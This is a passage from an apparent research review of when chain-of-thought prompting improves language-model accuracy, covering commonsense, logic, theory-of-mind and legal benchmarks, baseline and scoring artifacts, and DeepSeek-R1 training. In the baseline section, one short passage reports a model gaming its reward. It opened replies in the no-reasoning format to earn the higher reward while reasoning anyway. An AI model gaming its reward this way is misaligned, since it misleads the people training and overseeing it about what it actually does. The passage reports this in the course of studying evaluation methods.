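If written steps help only with arithmetic and formal rules, they should do little for questions that take several inferences but no calculation. MuSiQue is a good test because its questions chain facts together, like the one about France's capital. Chain-of-thought didn't help on it. Depth could explain this result, since a few lookups may fit into a single pass. From Prystawski and colleagues' theory, we would expect a gain, but MuSiQue questions normally come with passages that contain the facts, so the model doesn't have to bridge a gap in its training text.

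MuSR gives the opposite result. In one part of it, people in a story move objects around, and the model must say where a certain person would look for one of them. This takes no arithmetic, yet all nine models that Sprague and colleagues tested did better with chain-of-thought than without it when both prompts included worked examples. Their average accuracy rose from 49.7% to 63.7%. The model has to keep track of who saw which move, so the task is more like the cups than a trivia question. Written steps therefore seem to help with keeping track of anything that changes, not only with calculation. However, the stories contain only a few moves, so the theorem about depth doesn't predict the gain.

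Chain-of-thought's effect on StrategyQA depends on the model. With worked examples, it raised Qwen 2 7B's accuracy from 58.9% to 71.9% and lowered GPT-4o mini's from 86.2% to 83.0%. Sprague and colleagues' explanation is that the benchmark's questions take several steps but none is hard to carry out. That would account for GPT-4o mini's result but not for Qwen's 13-point gain. Perhaps the weaker model had learned the separate facts, such as the densities of a pear and of water, but could connect them only after writing them down, while the stronger one had already learned the connection.

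## Commonsense, verbal logic and social reasoning

On StrategyQA, chain-of-thought helped Qwen 2 7B but hurt GPT-4o mini. StrategyQA is one of five datasets in Sprague and colleagues' commonsense category. The category average rose by only 0.9 points with chain-of-thought, but the change varied by dataset. The table shows accuracy with direct answers and with chain-of-thought, without worked examples in the prompt.

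### Everyday facts and objects

| Dataset | Typical question | Average of 14 models | Models that improved | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Where on a river could someone catch water in an upright cup? | 79.2 → 77.9 (−1.3) | 4 | 87.3 → 86.5 |
| PIQA | What is the better way to cut a piece of glass? | 86.4 → 86.4 (0.0) | 8 | 95.5 → 95.9 |
| SIQA | Why did Anna bring her new neighbor a cake? | 68.2 → 66.9 (−1.3) | 4 | 81.5 → 81.9 |
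| WinoGrande | The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big. What is too big? | 71.8 → 74.1 (+2.3) | 10 | 86.5 → 89.7 |
| StrategyQA | Would a pear sink in water? | 68.7 → 73.0 (+4.3) | 11 | 85.5 → 84.5 |

(The SIQA question is an invented illustration, and the WinoGrande one is a classic puzzle of the same type.)

Chain-of-thought did not improve results on the first three datasets. The SIQA average may be somewhat unreliable, because three models scored between 33% and 41% with either method, close to guessing on questions with three options. Two of those models scored about 80% on CommonsenseQA, so the setup was probably at fault. With all three models excluded, chain-of-thought still lowered the SIQA average by 1.5 points.

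WinoGrande is a mild exception to the rule that chain-of-thought helps only on symbolic tasks. GPT-4o mini improved from 71.9% to 79.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 85.7% to 89.4%, perhaps because writing out both readings of the sentence before choosing one helps. Results also varied by developer, with both Gemini models doing 2 to 5 points worse with chain-of-thought on each of the first four datasets.

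Chain-of-thought raised scores the most on StrategyQA. Sprague and colleagues point out that its creators designed it to reward methods that break a question into steps. Weaker models benefited the most. The seven models that scored below 70% with direct answers gained 7.7 points on average, and the other seven gained 1.0.

Some of that gain may come from scoring. The scoring program found no answer in 11.7% of Gemma 2 9B's direct replies. If it counted those as wrong, Gemma got about 75% of its readable direct answers right, slightly more than the 73.7% it scored with chain-of-thought. Its 7.3-point gain would then be an artifact of the scoring. Most of the other models had far fewer unreadable replies, so scoring can't explain the whole pattern.

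A Chinese benchmark offers better evidence that reasoning helps models combine facts. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025) tested models on multi-step questions and on their sub-questions, which test recall of single facts. Qwen3 models did about equally well on the sub-questions with their reasoning mode on or off, but clearly better on the whole questions with it on. This fits the earlier explanation of why weaker models gained on StrategyQA.

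### Questions with a trap

Most of these datasets are several years old, and strong models do well on them. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions that should be easy for people but invite a wrong first answer. In one, someone has to return a rental car to an agency across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to get there too, but the short distance suggests walking.

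In Tang's comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.3% with built-in reasoning off and 80.3% with it on, while GPT-5.4 scored 70.7% and 74.0%. Developers have since released stronger models. The prompts also didn't forbid explanations, so the models could write some reasoning even with built-in reasoning off.

The gains are too small to mean much. According to the paper, each model answered every question ten times, but the reported total of 300 replies per model works out to three per question. If that total is right, the gains amount to nine or ten extra correct replies out of 300. Translating the questions into Chinese raised Opus 4.6's score without reasoning by 6 points, twice as much as reasoning did in English.

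Results for the 20 question types are even less certain, since each type has only five questions. On questions about social intent, reasoning raised Opus 4.6's accuracy by 33 points and GPT-5.4's by 27. On questions about simple physics, it lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 27 points. Tang calls this the "overthinking paradox", in which a model starts with the right answer and then reasons its way to a wrong one. If there were 15 replies per type, a drop of 27 points is four replies. The gain on social intent is a little more credible because both models showed it.

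### Deduction and legal arguments

"Verbal logic" covers at least two kinds of task. In the first, the text states the rules. If every bird on an island can swim, and Pip is a bird on the island, then Pip can swim. FOLIO and ContextHub contain harder problems of this kind. In the second, the reader has to judge an ordinary argument, as in the logical reasoning questions on the American law school admission test (LSAT). For example, someone argues that a city's lower speed limit must have worked because accidents fell after the change, and the reader has to decide which new fact would most weaken that conclusion.

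The table gives more of Sprague and colleagues' results, again without worked examples. For ContextHub, it shows the easier of two levels.

| Task | Direct → chain-of-thought | CoT gain | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextHub, abductive | 44.3 → 56.7 | +12.4 | 14 of 14 |
| ContextHub, deductive | 41.3 → 53.0 | +11.7 | 13 of 14 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 61.9 → 72.3 | +10.4 | 13 of 13 |
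| FOLIO | 58.1 → 64.7 | +6.6 | 12 of 14 |
| LSAT, analytical reasoning | 25.9 → 28.0 | +2.1 | 10 of 14 |
| LSAT, reading comprehension | 73.5 → 73.2 | −0.3 | 6 of 14 |
| LSAT, logical reasoning | 65.9 → 65.2 | −0.7 | 7 of 14 |

Chain-of-thought helped little, if at all, on the LSAT questions, but it did help on the other four verbal logic tasks. It helped most where the text or the task supplied a rule to apply.

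Worked examples in the prompt increased the gains from chain-of-thought on one benchmark and reduced them on another. On ContextHub's easier deductive problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash gained 9 points without examples and 40 with them (from 49.8% to 89.3%). On FOLIO, the four models in the planning experiment gained 4.9 points without examples and 1.0 with them, because the examples improved direct answers more than chain-of-thought answers. The examples may have made it clearer when to answer "unknown" rather than "false".

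The LSAT's analytical questions don't fit the symbolic explanation. They are logic games, such as scheduling seven speakers under a list of restrictions. They are as symbolic as FOLIO, yet chain-of-thought improved scores by only about 2 points on average. The games were probably too hard for these models with or without chain-of-thought. The best chain-of-thought result was 38.3%, and guessing would score about 20%. A small gain can therefore mean either that the task didn't need reasoning or that the models' reasoning wasn't good enough.

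Scoring problems may explain why GPT-4o gained 6.7 points from chain-of-thought on LSAT reading comprehension, which seems to contradict the averages. The scoring program found no answer in 9.7% of the model's direct replies. If those counted as wrong, GPT-4o got about 90% of the readable direct replies right, more than the 88.1% it scored with chain-of-thought.

### Murder mysteries and court decisions

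Each of MuSR's murder mysteries has two suspects, and the model must judge whether each had the motive, means and opportunity. The story doesn't state any of these six judgments outright, though a suspect's job, for instance, might imply access to the weapon. Once the model has written down all six, it only has to compare two short lists.

All 13 models evaluated on this test improved with chain-of-thought. GPT-4o rose from 70.8% to 87.6%, but Qwen 2 7B only from 53.2% to 59.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. This is consistent with the earlier suggestion that writing facts down helps only if the model can extract them.

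Real legal cases also involve rules and messy facts. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces MSLR, a benchmark built from 1,389 Chinese decisions on insider trading. The model reads the facts of a case and decides who is liable and why. Its score is the share of the legal experts' reasoning steps that appear in its answer.

The study tested whether models do better when experts prescribe the reasoning steps. The steps began with how the inside information arose, then covered who knew it, who traded and what they gained, and ended with the law and the penalty. The study can't measure the gain from CoT itself, because even its standard prompt asked for a complete chain of reasoning.

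The experts' order raised GPT-4o's score from 66.1% to 71.8% and helped all four models with legal training, by 0.2 to 6.7 points. But it lowered the scores of four of the seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 65.8% to 58.6%, and QwQ-32B from 65.7% to 55.5%. Legal experts who read the replies found that the imposed order led reasoning models to misapply provisions and invent analysis. Letting each model plan its own steps first worked better than the experts' order.

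A second score, for the logical quality of the answer, fell much further. DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 94.8 to 62.7 out of 100. DeepSeek-R1 was also the judge, which may have raised the scores of its own unguided answers, though its grades matched those of legal experts on 88% of 380 replies. A detailed reasoning template that helps an ordinary model can hurt the performance of one that has already learned its own way of reasoning.

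### What other people believe

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want or feel. The standard test is a story in which Sally puts an object in one place and Anne moves it while Sally is away. The correct prediction is that Sally will look for the object where she left it.

In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on three benchmarks. In HiToM, models read stories in which people move an object between containers, then answer questions about where one person thinks another thinks it is, with up to four layers of belief. In ToMATO, they answer questions about what speakers in a conversation are thinking. ToMBench has questions about a wide range of beliefs, emotions and intentions, such as why one girl smiles at another in a playground.

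| Without → with built-in reasoning | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, mode off → on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, mode off → on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

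Reasoning models did better than non-reasoning models in all five comparisons on ToMBench, but worse in all five on ToMATO and in three of five on HiToM. Gong and colleagues conclude that reasoning models' success in mathematics doesn't fully carry over to social questions, and that long deliberation makes models fail. When o3 answered HiToM questions with more reasoning effort, its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 69.3%.

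But a limit on reply length may explain much of this. Gong and colleagues capped output at 2,048 tokens (roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English) where they could. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster at that length, so many of these replies may have been cut off before they reached an answer.

The proposed remedies also fit this explanation. When Gong and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above its score without reasoning. Removing the answer options raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 54.9% to 69.1%. Gong and colleagues think the options lead a reasoning model to look for a justification for each one instead of working out the answer. With 15 containers to choose from, that would also use many tokens.

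An ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, which led to much shorter replies, raised accuracy on HiToM from 66.5% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 52.5% to 64.7% for Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off. HiToM questions require the model to keep track of who was in the room each time an object was moved. MuSR's stories about moved objects require much the same tracking, and chain-of-thought helped there as well. Why a child smiles at another child is also a theory-of-mind question, but of a different kind.

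de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They gave several models psychological tests designed for people, and tested Claude both with and without its reasoning mode. Both versions had perfect scores on the Sally-Anne stories. On stories with several layers of belief, Claude got 100% with reasoning and 92% without.

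The larger difference came on new versions of familiar tests, with small changes that reverse the answer. In one familiar test, a person finds a closed box with a misleading label and believes the label. In the altered version, Jake fills a shoe box with toys himself and then labels it "nike shoes". When asked what Jake believes is inside, Claude answered Nike shoes without reasoning. It corrected itself when asked why, and the researchers gave it half credit. Across 14 altered questions, Claude earned 10 points with reasoning and 7 without.

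Fourteen questions is a very small sample, and both versions failed the same four. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. With reasoning on, Claude identified the story as a classic false-belief test and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think that picturing the scene would make the difference from the classic test obvious, presumably because Adu would see the flower as soon as he came back.

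They conclude that reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already find, rather than giving it a new social ability. Their evidence is limited but consistent with the HiToM results for chain-of-thought prompts. The two studies disagree less than it seems, since the strongest evidence of harm in the first may come from that study's token limit.

### Predicting a reaction

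Social reasoning is harder to score in real conversations than in test stories about objects in boxes. *PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to change it, and can mark a reply that succeeded. In one task, a model reads a post and two replies and picks the reply that changed the poster's mind. In another, it reads a post and one reply and predicts the belief, emotion and intent in the poster's response, choosing from four options for each.

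| Qwen3.5 model, reasoning off → on | More persuasive reply | Belief | Emotion | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 64.0 → 66.5 | 66.0 → 63.5 | 25.3 → 25.0 | 60.8 → 60.5 |
| 35 billion | 75.0 → 73.0 | 71.8 → 69.8 | 35.8 → 41.3 | 73.8 → 66.5 |
| 397 billion | 76.0 → 73.0 | 80.5 → 79.0 | 41.0 → 48.8 | 75.0 → 74.5 |

Reasoning helped the two larger models predict emotions. It lowered accuracy on beliefs at all three model sizes, but only by 1.5 to 2.5 points, or 6 to 10 questions out of 400. Zamani and colleagues suggest that people state their beliefs more openly, while emotions show only in subtle cues that are easier to catch with careful reading. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

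The correct answers for emotion are also the least certain. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the answer options, including the correct ones, based on the writer's actual response. When three people who could see that response chose among the options, any two agreed on the emotion only 70% to 75% of the time. A gain of 8 points on these questions is interesting but not strong evidence that reasoning improves a model's understanding of feelings.

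### Tasks on which thinking also hurts people

People do worse at some tasks when they think aloud. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used this finding to predict where chain-of-thought would hurt models, because testing one benchmark after another is slow. They chose six kinds of task on which deliberation lowers human performance and ran models on them with and without written reasoning.

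On three of them, models also got worse:

- Learning a hidden grammar. People see strings of letters that follow unstated rules, then judge whether new strings belong. They often do this better by feel than by trying to state the rules.
- Recognizing a face. Describing a face in words can make it harder to pick out later.
- Learning categories with exceptions. Someone who tries to explain the categories tends to look for one general rule, and is slower to learn the cases that break it.

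The human parallel failed on the remaining tasks, where *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the effects as mixed. This makes sense if thinking hurts people for reasons that don't apply to a model. For example, a person who deliberates may forget some of the details, while a model still has the whole prompt as input for every token it writes. Human psychology is therefore a good source of tasks where chain-of-thought might hurt a model, but each task has to be tested separately.

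Developers have since replaced the 2024 models used in these experiments, but the results remain counterexamples to the idea that reasoning can at worst waste tokens. The hidden grammar task also does not fit a simple division of tasks by symbolic content, because a grammar is a formal system and reasoning still hurt performance. Unlike FOLIO, which gives the model rules to apply, this task requires the model to discover the rules from examples.

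Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss with images in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, which tested 14 models without built-in reasoning. Chain-of-thought lowered average accuracy by 4.6 points on locating things in a picture, 4.8 on counting objects and 3.3 on questions that combine a picture with outside knowledge, but raised it by 6.1 points on mathematics problems with images. In a separate analysis, reasoning models rechecked the image less and less as their replies went on, so a long chain may build on a mistaken first impression of the picture.

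### Why the gain is often missing

A model may lack the fact a question depends on. If it has never learned whether a pear is denser than water, writing more text won't supply the answer. The Chinese benchmark supports this explanation, since reasoning left accuracy on single facts about the same. But a missing fact can't explain why reasoning lowers a score, because the model lacks the fact whether or not it reasons.

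Another possibility is that models already do too well on these tasks to improve much. GPT-4o answered 95.5% of PIQA questions correctly without reasoning, and the stronger models gained least on StrategyQA. *SyntaxBench* shows that reasoning can even lower scores that are already high. With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% on its character tasks without reasoning and 88.6% with it. The scoring program could read every reply, so the answer format didn't cause the drop.

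A ceiling effect doesn't explain the CommonsenseQA results, though. Without chain-of-thought, Llama 3.1 8B answered a quarter of the questions wrong and Llama 2 7B almost half, so both had room to improve. With it, their accuracy fell by 6.4 and 5.2 points. Some of the remaining errors may be on questions whose official answer is debatable, like the toy car that could be in a child's room or in a house. More reasoning wouldn't help a model guess which of two sensible answers the benchmark counts as correct.

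Those losses mean that chain-of-thought replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. If it lowers a score by 6 points, at least 6% of all questions went from right to wrong, and more if others went from wrong to right. Losses can occur even when the average CoT gain is near zero, because a method that corrects 10% of the answers and spoils another 10% has a gain of zero.

Chain-of-thought probably causes some failures by overriding a correct first answer, but averages can't show how often. Answers also change by chance, especially when the model samples them. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could ask each question many times, both directly and with chain-of-thought. If the model is nearly always right when it answers directly but usually wrong with chain-of-thought, the reasoning is at fault. If it's nearly always wrong both ways, it may lack the knowledge. Sprague and colleagues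 published all their models' replies, so anyone can count the overturned answers on CommonsenseQA. However, they used greedy decoding, and one reply per method can't show how often a model would give each answer.

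## How the choice of baseline changes the measured gain

A CoT gain is meant to measure how much a model's score improves when it writes out its reasoning before answering. But the model may also write out its reasoning when an evaluator asks for the answer alone. The baseline score then includes part of the benefit, so the measured gain understates the effect of CoT.

Ariel and colleagues told a model to give only the final answer to a MATH-500 question about dividing 10 by 2/3. The model began by explaining how to divide by a fraction and wrote 84 tokens. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined, nothing prevented replies like this.

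### Asking for an answer and forcing one

To measure the effect, Ariel and colleagues had 29 open-weight models answer every question in three ways:

- Chain-of-thought: the prompt asks the model to reason step by step.
- Requested baseline: the prompt asks for the final answer alone, and the model writes what it likes.
- Forced baseline: the evaluator writes the opening of the answer into the model's reply. The model continues from there, and the software stops it after at most 16 tokens.

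The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard. The team held out HotpotQA to test its findings after finishing the other analyses, and allowed 64 tokens on that dataset because some answers are long names. It ran every condition with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates so that no single wording decided the result.

The share of a model's requested answers that were longer than 16 tokens, w, averaged 43% on both mathematics benchmarks and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, it ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others.

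A long answer may just restate the question without any reasoning, so a judge model checked 2,525 requested answers for steps not stated in the question. It found such steps in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, but in at most 1% of the short ones.

The wording of the request made a large difference to how much the models wrote. With no instruction about written working, every GSM8K answer was long. When the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers were still long. In all 13 models whose amount of writing (w) varied substantially between four wordings on GSM8K, requested accuracy rose with w. Forced accuracy hardly changed.

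How often models show their reasoning also depends on the form of the question. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six models with built-in reasoning off or at its lowest setting. When the models were not told to skip the reasoning, it appeared in 5% of replies to yes-or-no questions, 46% of replies to multiple-choice questions and almost 100% of replies to open-ended mathematics questions. Telling them to answer "directly without any reasoning" cut these shares to 0.1%, 5% and 62%.

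That pattern depends on question format as well as mathematics. Lei and colleagues rewrote the same numerical questions in different formats for one model, Qwen3-32B. The model reasoned in 87% of its replies to multiple-choice questions, and in 37% when it only had to say whether a proposed answer was correct.

Training may encourage models to reason when they shouldn't. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model received a higher reward for answering in its no-reasoning mode. The software identified that mode by how a reply began, so the model could open a reply in the no-reasoning format, reason anyway and still receive the higher reward.

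### How much the gain changes

The clearest case is the commercial model Qwen4-Max. With its reasoning mode off, it gained only 2.7 points from chain-of-thought on MATH-500 when compared with its requested answers, but 16.0 points when compared with its forced answers. Of the requested answers, 79% were long. The judge read 80 of the model's long answers to mathematics questions and found reasoning in all of them.

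Ariel and colleagues also compared accuracy on the same questions across the 29 open models. When models were asked for a direct answer on MATH-500 but wrote a long one, they were correct 38.0% of the time. On those questions, forced answers were correct 17.7% of the time and chain-of-thought answers 46.9%. The long "direct" answers were much closer in accuracy to chain-of-thought answers than to forced ones.

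Models differ so much in how often they do this that the choice of baseline also changes which of them appear to gain most. Among all pairs of models, changing the baseline reversed which one gained more in 18% to 21% of pairs on the three benchmarks, while switching between two random templates did so in only 4% to 8%.

Near-ties account for some of the reversals, but not most of those on MATH-500. In 314 of its 406 model pairs, the two gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines, and 50 of those pairs still reversed.

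Some published conclusions also depend on the baseline, such as the conclusion that larger models gain more from chain-of-thought. On MATH-500, this held in seven of eight model series under the requested baseline but in only four under the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six under the requested baseline and eight under the forced one.

The choice of baseline also changes the measured effect of adding five solved questions that show only the answers. On GSM8K, these examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 points when the prompt asked for an answer and raised it by 2.9 points when the evaluator forced one. Accuracy fell in the first case because the examples nearly stopped the models from writing out their working unprompted, cutting w from 44% to 4%.

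This also suggests that the count of 16 out of 20 overstates the problem. It includes studies such as Wei and colleagues' original one, whose direct prompts contained examples that gave only the answer. The model could still have reasoned before answering, but the examples probably prevented most of that.

### Correcting for hidden reasoning

Ariel and colleagues propose a simple correction. Let C be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought and F its accuracy with forced answers. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chains of thought, and short ones as accurate as forced answers. The requested accuracy R is then a mixture of the two:

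R = w · C + (1 − w) · F

Subtracting this from C gives the gain that the requested baseline should show:

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F)

The table works this out for two invented models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought accuracy, C | 80% | 70% |
| Forced accuracy, F | 40% | 40% |
| Share of long requested answers, w | 60% | 10% |
| Requested accuracy, R | 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64% | 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 40 = 43% |
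| Gain over forced answers, C − F | 40 points | 30 points |
| Gain over requested answers, (1 − w)(C − F) | 0.4 × 40 = 16 points | 0.9 × 30 = 27 points |

Model A gains more from reasoning than Model B. But B appears to gain more when the baseline is each model's score when asked to answer directly, because A still reasoned in most of those answers.

For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, the formula gives 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. Using the formula in reverse is less reliable. Dividing 2.7 by 0.21 gives 12.9 points, about 3 short of the measured 16.0, and the error grows as w approaches 100%.

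The correction helps a team that has forced-baseline results but will run its models with an ordinary request. Suppose the team can use chain-of-thought on only a third of its models and wants to pick those that gain most. On MATH-500, picking by forced-baseline gains lost 13.2 points per chosen model compared with the best possible choice, while picking by corrected gains lost 0.8 points. The team can calculate w from the lengths of the replies alone, without an answer key.

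The correction worked less well on GSM8K. Forced gains ordered 83 of 406 pairs differently from requested gains, and the correction reduced that to 48. The correction failed on HotpotQA, where the number of misplaced pairs rose from 84 to 88. Length is a poor sign of reasoning on HotpotQA because the answers themselves can be long, and only 20% of the long answers contained reasoning. Raising the cutoff to 64 tokens didn't help because most replies with reasoning were shorter than that.

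The assumption behind the formula is also only roughly true. For the median model on MATH-500, long requested answers closed only about half of the gap between forced and chain-of-thought accuracy.

### Do the gains still concentrate in mathematics?

Hidden reasoning could undermine this finding if it occurred mainly on non-symbolic tasks, because it would hide a real benefit there. Ariel and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. The table gives the open models' median gain. Its last column estimates how many of all requested answers contained reasoning, based on the share of long answers and the judge's verdicts.

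| Benchmark | Gain over requested answers | Gain over forced answers | Requested answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 50.6 | 59.0 | 28% |
| MATH-500 | 31.0 | 43.6 | 29% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 20.5 | 23.7 | 14% |
| HotpotQA | 1.6 | 0.7 | 7% |

Switching the baseline to forced answers raises the gain by 8 to 13 points in mathematics and lowers it by about 1 point on HotpotQA, which widens the gap between them. The gap also widens within BIG-Bench Hard, where algorithmic tasks gained 14.5 points more than language tasks under the requested baseline and 18.2 points more under the forced one.

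None of these benchmarks tests everyday common sense, so there could still be a hidden gain there. Lei and colleagues found that models seldom reasoned unasked on yes-or-no questions like those in StrategyQA, which makes a hidden gain unlikely for such questions. It is more plausible for multiple-choice questions like those in CommonsenseQA, if the prompt doesn't ask for only the answer.

Sprague and colleagues asked for a direct answer and checked the replies. An appendix to their paper lists the average character position at which the answer begins for each model and dataset. Most of the averages for direct answers are below 30, but two, at 70 and 87, exceed the paper's stated maximum of 60.

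These averages are low enough that only a few direct replies could have had much text before the answer. On GSM8K, GPT-4o's direct answers began at character 28 on average, and its chain-of-thought answers at character 1,035. Even if all its other direct answers began at the first character, at most 28 / 1,035 = 2.7% could have begun at character 1,035 or later. On CommonsenseQA the limit is about 1%.

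Sixty characters are enough for a short calculation, and the problem about Courtney needs only "48 / 1.2 = 40". The averages presumably also exclude replies in which the scoring program found no answer, and some of those may have been long. Still, hidden reasoning can't plausibly explain why chain-of-thought failed to help on commonsense questions in these experiments.

Their survey of 110 papers did not check whether direct answers contained reasoning. It found an average gain of 12.3 points in mathematics, less than half of the 27.6 points in the team's own experiments. The difference may be due to the papers' use of other models and datasets, but reasoning in their direct answers could also have contributed. If so, the survey understates the gain in mathematics.

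### When the scoring creates the gain

Hidden reasoning makes the gain from chain-of-thought look smaller. Mistakes in extracting the model's answers can make it look much larger, and they affect non-symbolic tasks as easily as symbolic ones.

Ariel and colleagues scored most replies in two ways. Strict scoring accepts a correct answer only in the required format, with a box around the final answer. Content scoring also accepts correct answers in other formats. Human raters checked 215 answers that only content scoring had accepted and judged 98% of them correct.

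Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, one of six larger models in the study, shows how much this can matter. It usually wrote the answer without the box when asked to answer directly, but nearly always used the box with chain-of-thought.

| Benchmark | Requested accuracy, strict → content | CoT gain, strict | CoT gain, content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11.4 → 40.2 | 85.4 | 56.8 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 46.3 | 81.7 | 47.0 |
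| BIG-Bench Hard | 50.0 → 65.1 | 41.5 | 27.7 |
| HotpotQA | 18.8 → 61.3 | 42.8 | 2.9 |

On HotpotQA, chain-of-thought gains 43 points under strict scoring but only 3 without it. Anyone who saw only the strict results would conclude that chain-of-thought greatly helps this model combine facts from several passages.

Even when the baseline forces the model to answer, the measured gain depends on how answers are scored. On BIG-Bench Hard, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash often gave the right option in a form that strict scoring rejected. Its gain over forced answers was 69.1 points with strict scoring and 26.4 with content scoring.

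Sprague and colleagues' tailored scoring programs kept most errors of this kind small. But unreadable replies may have inflated GPT-4o's gain on FOLIO, as they may have on LSAT reading comprehension. The program found no answer in 12.3% of the model's direct replies to FOLIO. If those replies were scored as wrong, excluding them reduces the gain from 17.2 points to about 8. An error of that size would still leave most of a 50-point gain on GSM8K, but it could erase the small gains that determine whether chain-of-thought helps outside mathematics.

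### What forcing does to a model

The forced baseline seems cleaner because it leaves the model almost no room to reason. But it also makes the model continue an answer that someone else started, which is unusual and can itself change the model's accuracy.

When Lei and colleagues told four models to answer yes-or-no questions directly, almost none of the replies contained reasoning, and accuracy was about 84%. When they began the answer for the models instead, accuracy fell to about 75%. There was almost no written reasoning left to remove, so the 9-point loss must have some other cause. Some replies in these tests left the answer box empty or never closed it, which may explain part of the loss.

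An evaluator who used only these forced answers as the baseline might credit chain-of-thought with 9 extra points on yes-or-no questions. On open-ended mathematics, starting the answer for the models lowered accuracy by 51 points compared with leaving them free to work. The missing reasoning probably explains most of that drop, but the yes-or-no result suggests it may not explain all of it.

Forcing can also raise accuracy. In Ariel and colleagues' study, when Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was asked for direct answers to MATH-500 questions, it gave long answers to only 4% of them and scored 36.2%. When forced to answer directly, it scored 50.7%. The correction can't account for such a model because w is never negative, so the formula can only lower the forced gain or leave it unchanged. Here the gain over requested answers is larger than the gain over forced ones.

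Neither baseline therefore isolates the effect of written reasoning. The requested baseline is more useful to people who will ask a model for a short answer, because it measures the performance they will get, including the effect of any reasoning the model adds. But its result depends on the prompt's wording. Changing one sentence reversed the order of 13% of model pairs on GSM8K, compared with 1% when answers were forced. The forced baseline better measures what the written steps contribute, provided that short requested answers score about the same as forced ones.

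When they differ, as they do for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the forcing itself has an effect. This comparison requires a service that lets the evaluator begin the model's reply, which not all commercial services allow.

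## Models trained to reason before answering

Qwen4-Max often reasoned even when a prompt asked for only the answer. Training teaches reasoning models to reason by default before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek described this kind of training in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

### Rewarding correct answers

The training uses questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and programming problems. DeepSeek started from a model with no special training in reasoning and repeated these steps:

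1. The model receives a question, with an instruction to write its reasoning first and then its answer.
2. It generates 16 complete replies.
3. A program rewards each reply. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes the reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A second reward, with the same weight, is for following the format.
4. An update to the model makes replies with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

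The size of the update depends on how far a reply's reward r is from the average of its group:

A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation)

If all 16 replies follow the format and four are correct, A is about 1.7 for the correct replies and −0.6 for the wrong ones. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

The reward used to train DeepSeek's R1-Zero did not depend on the content or length of its reasoning, yet its replies grew steadily longer during training. The model began to check its steps and try other approaches. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with voting. Length and accuracy both jumped when DeepSeek raised the limit on replies from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. R1-Zero's replies mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, so DeepSeek added training on readable examples to make R1.

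Researchers disagree about whether training a model to reason gives it new abilities. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes one study in which the original model caught up with the trained one when both had enough attempts at each question. This suggests that training mainly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach. In another study, the trained model found solutions that the original never produced. Both may be right if reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities only when earlier training has taught it the basic skills to combine.

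In either case, the trained model writes out its steps without a special prompt. People mainly used "Let's think step by step" to get a model to do that, so the phrase should add much less to a reasoning model.

### What a reasoning prompt still adds

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested this on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. They asked five ordinary models and three reasoning models every question 25 times with each of three prompts. One prompt required a direct answer without explanation or thinking, one included "Think step by step", and one had no instruction about how to answer.

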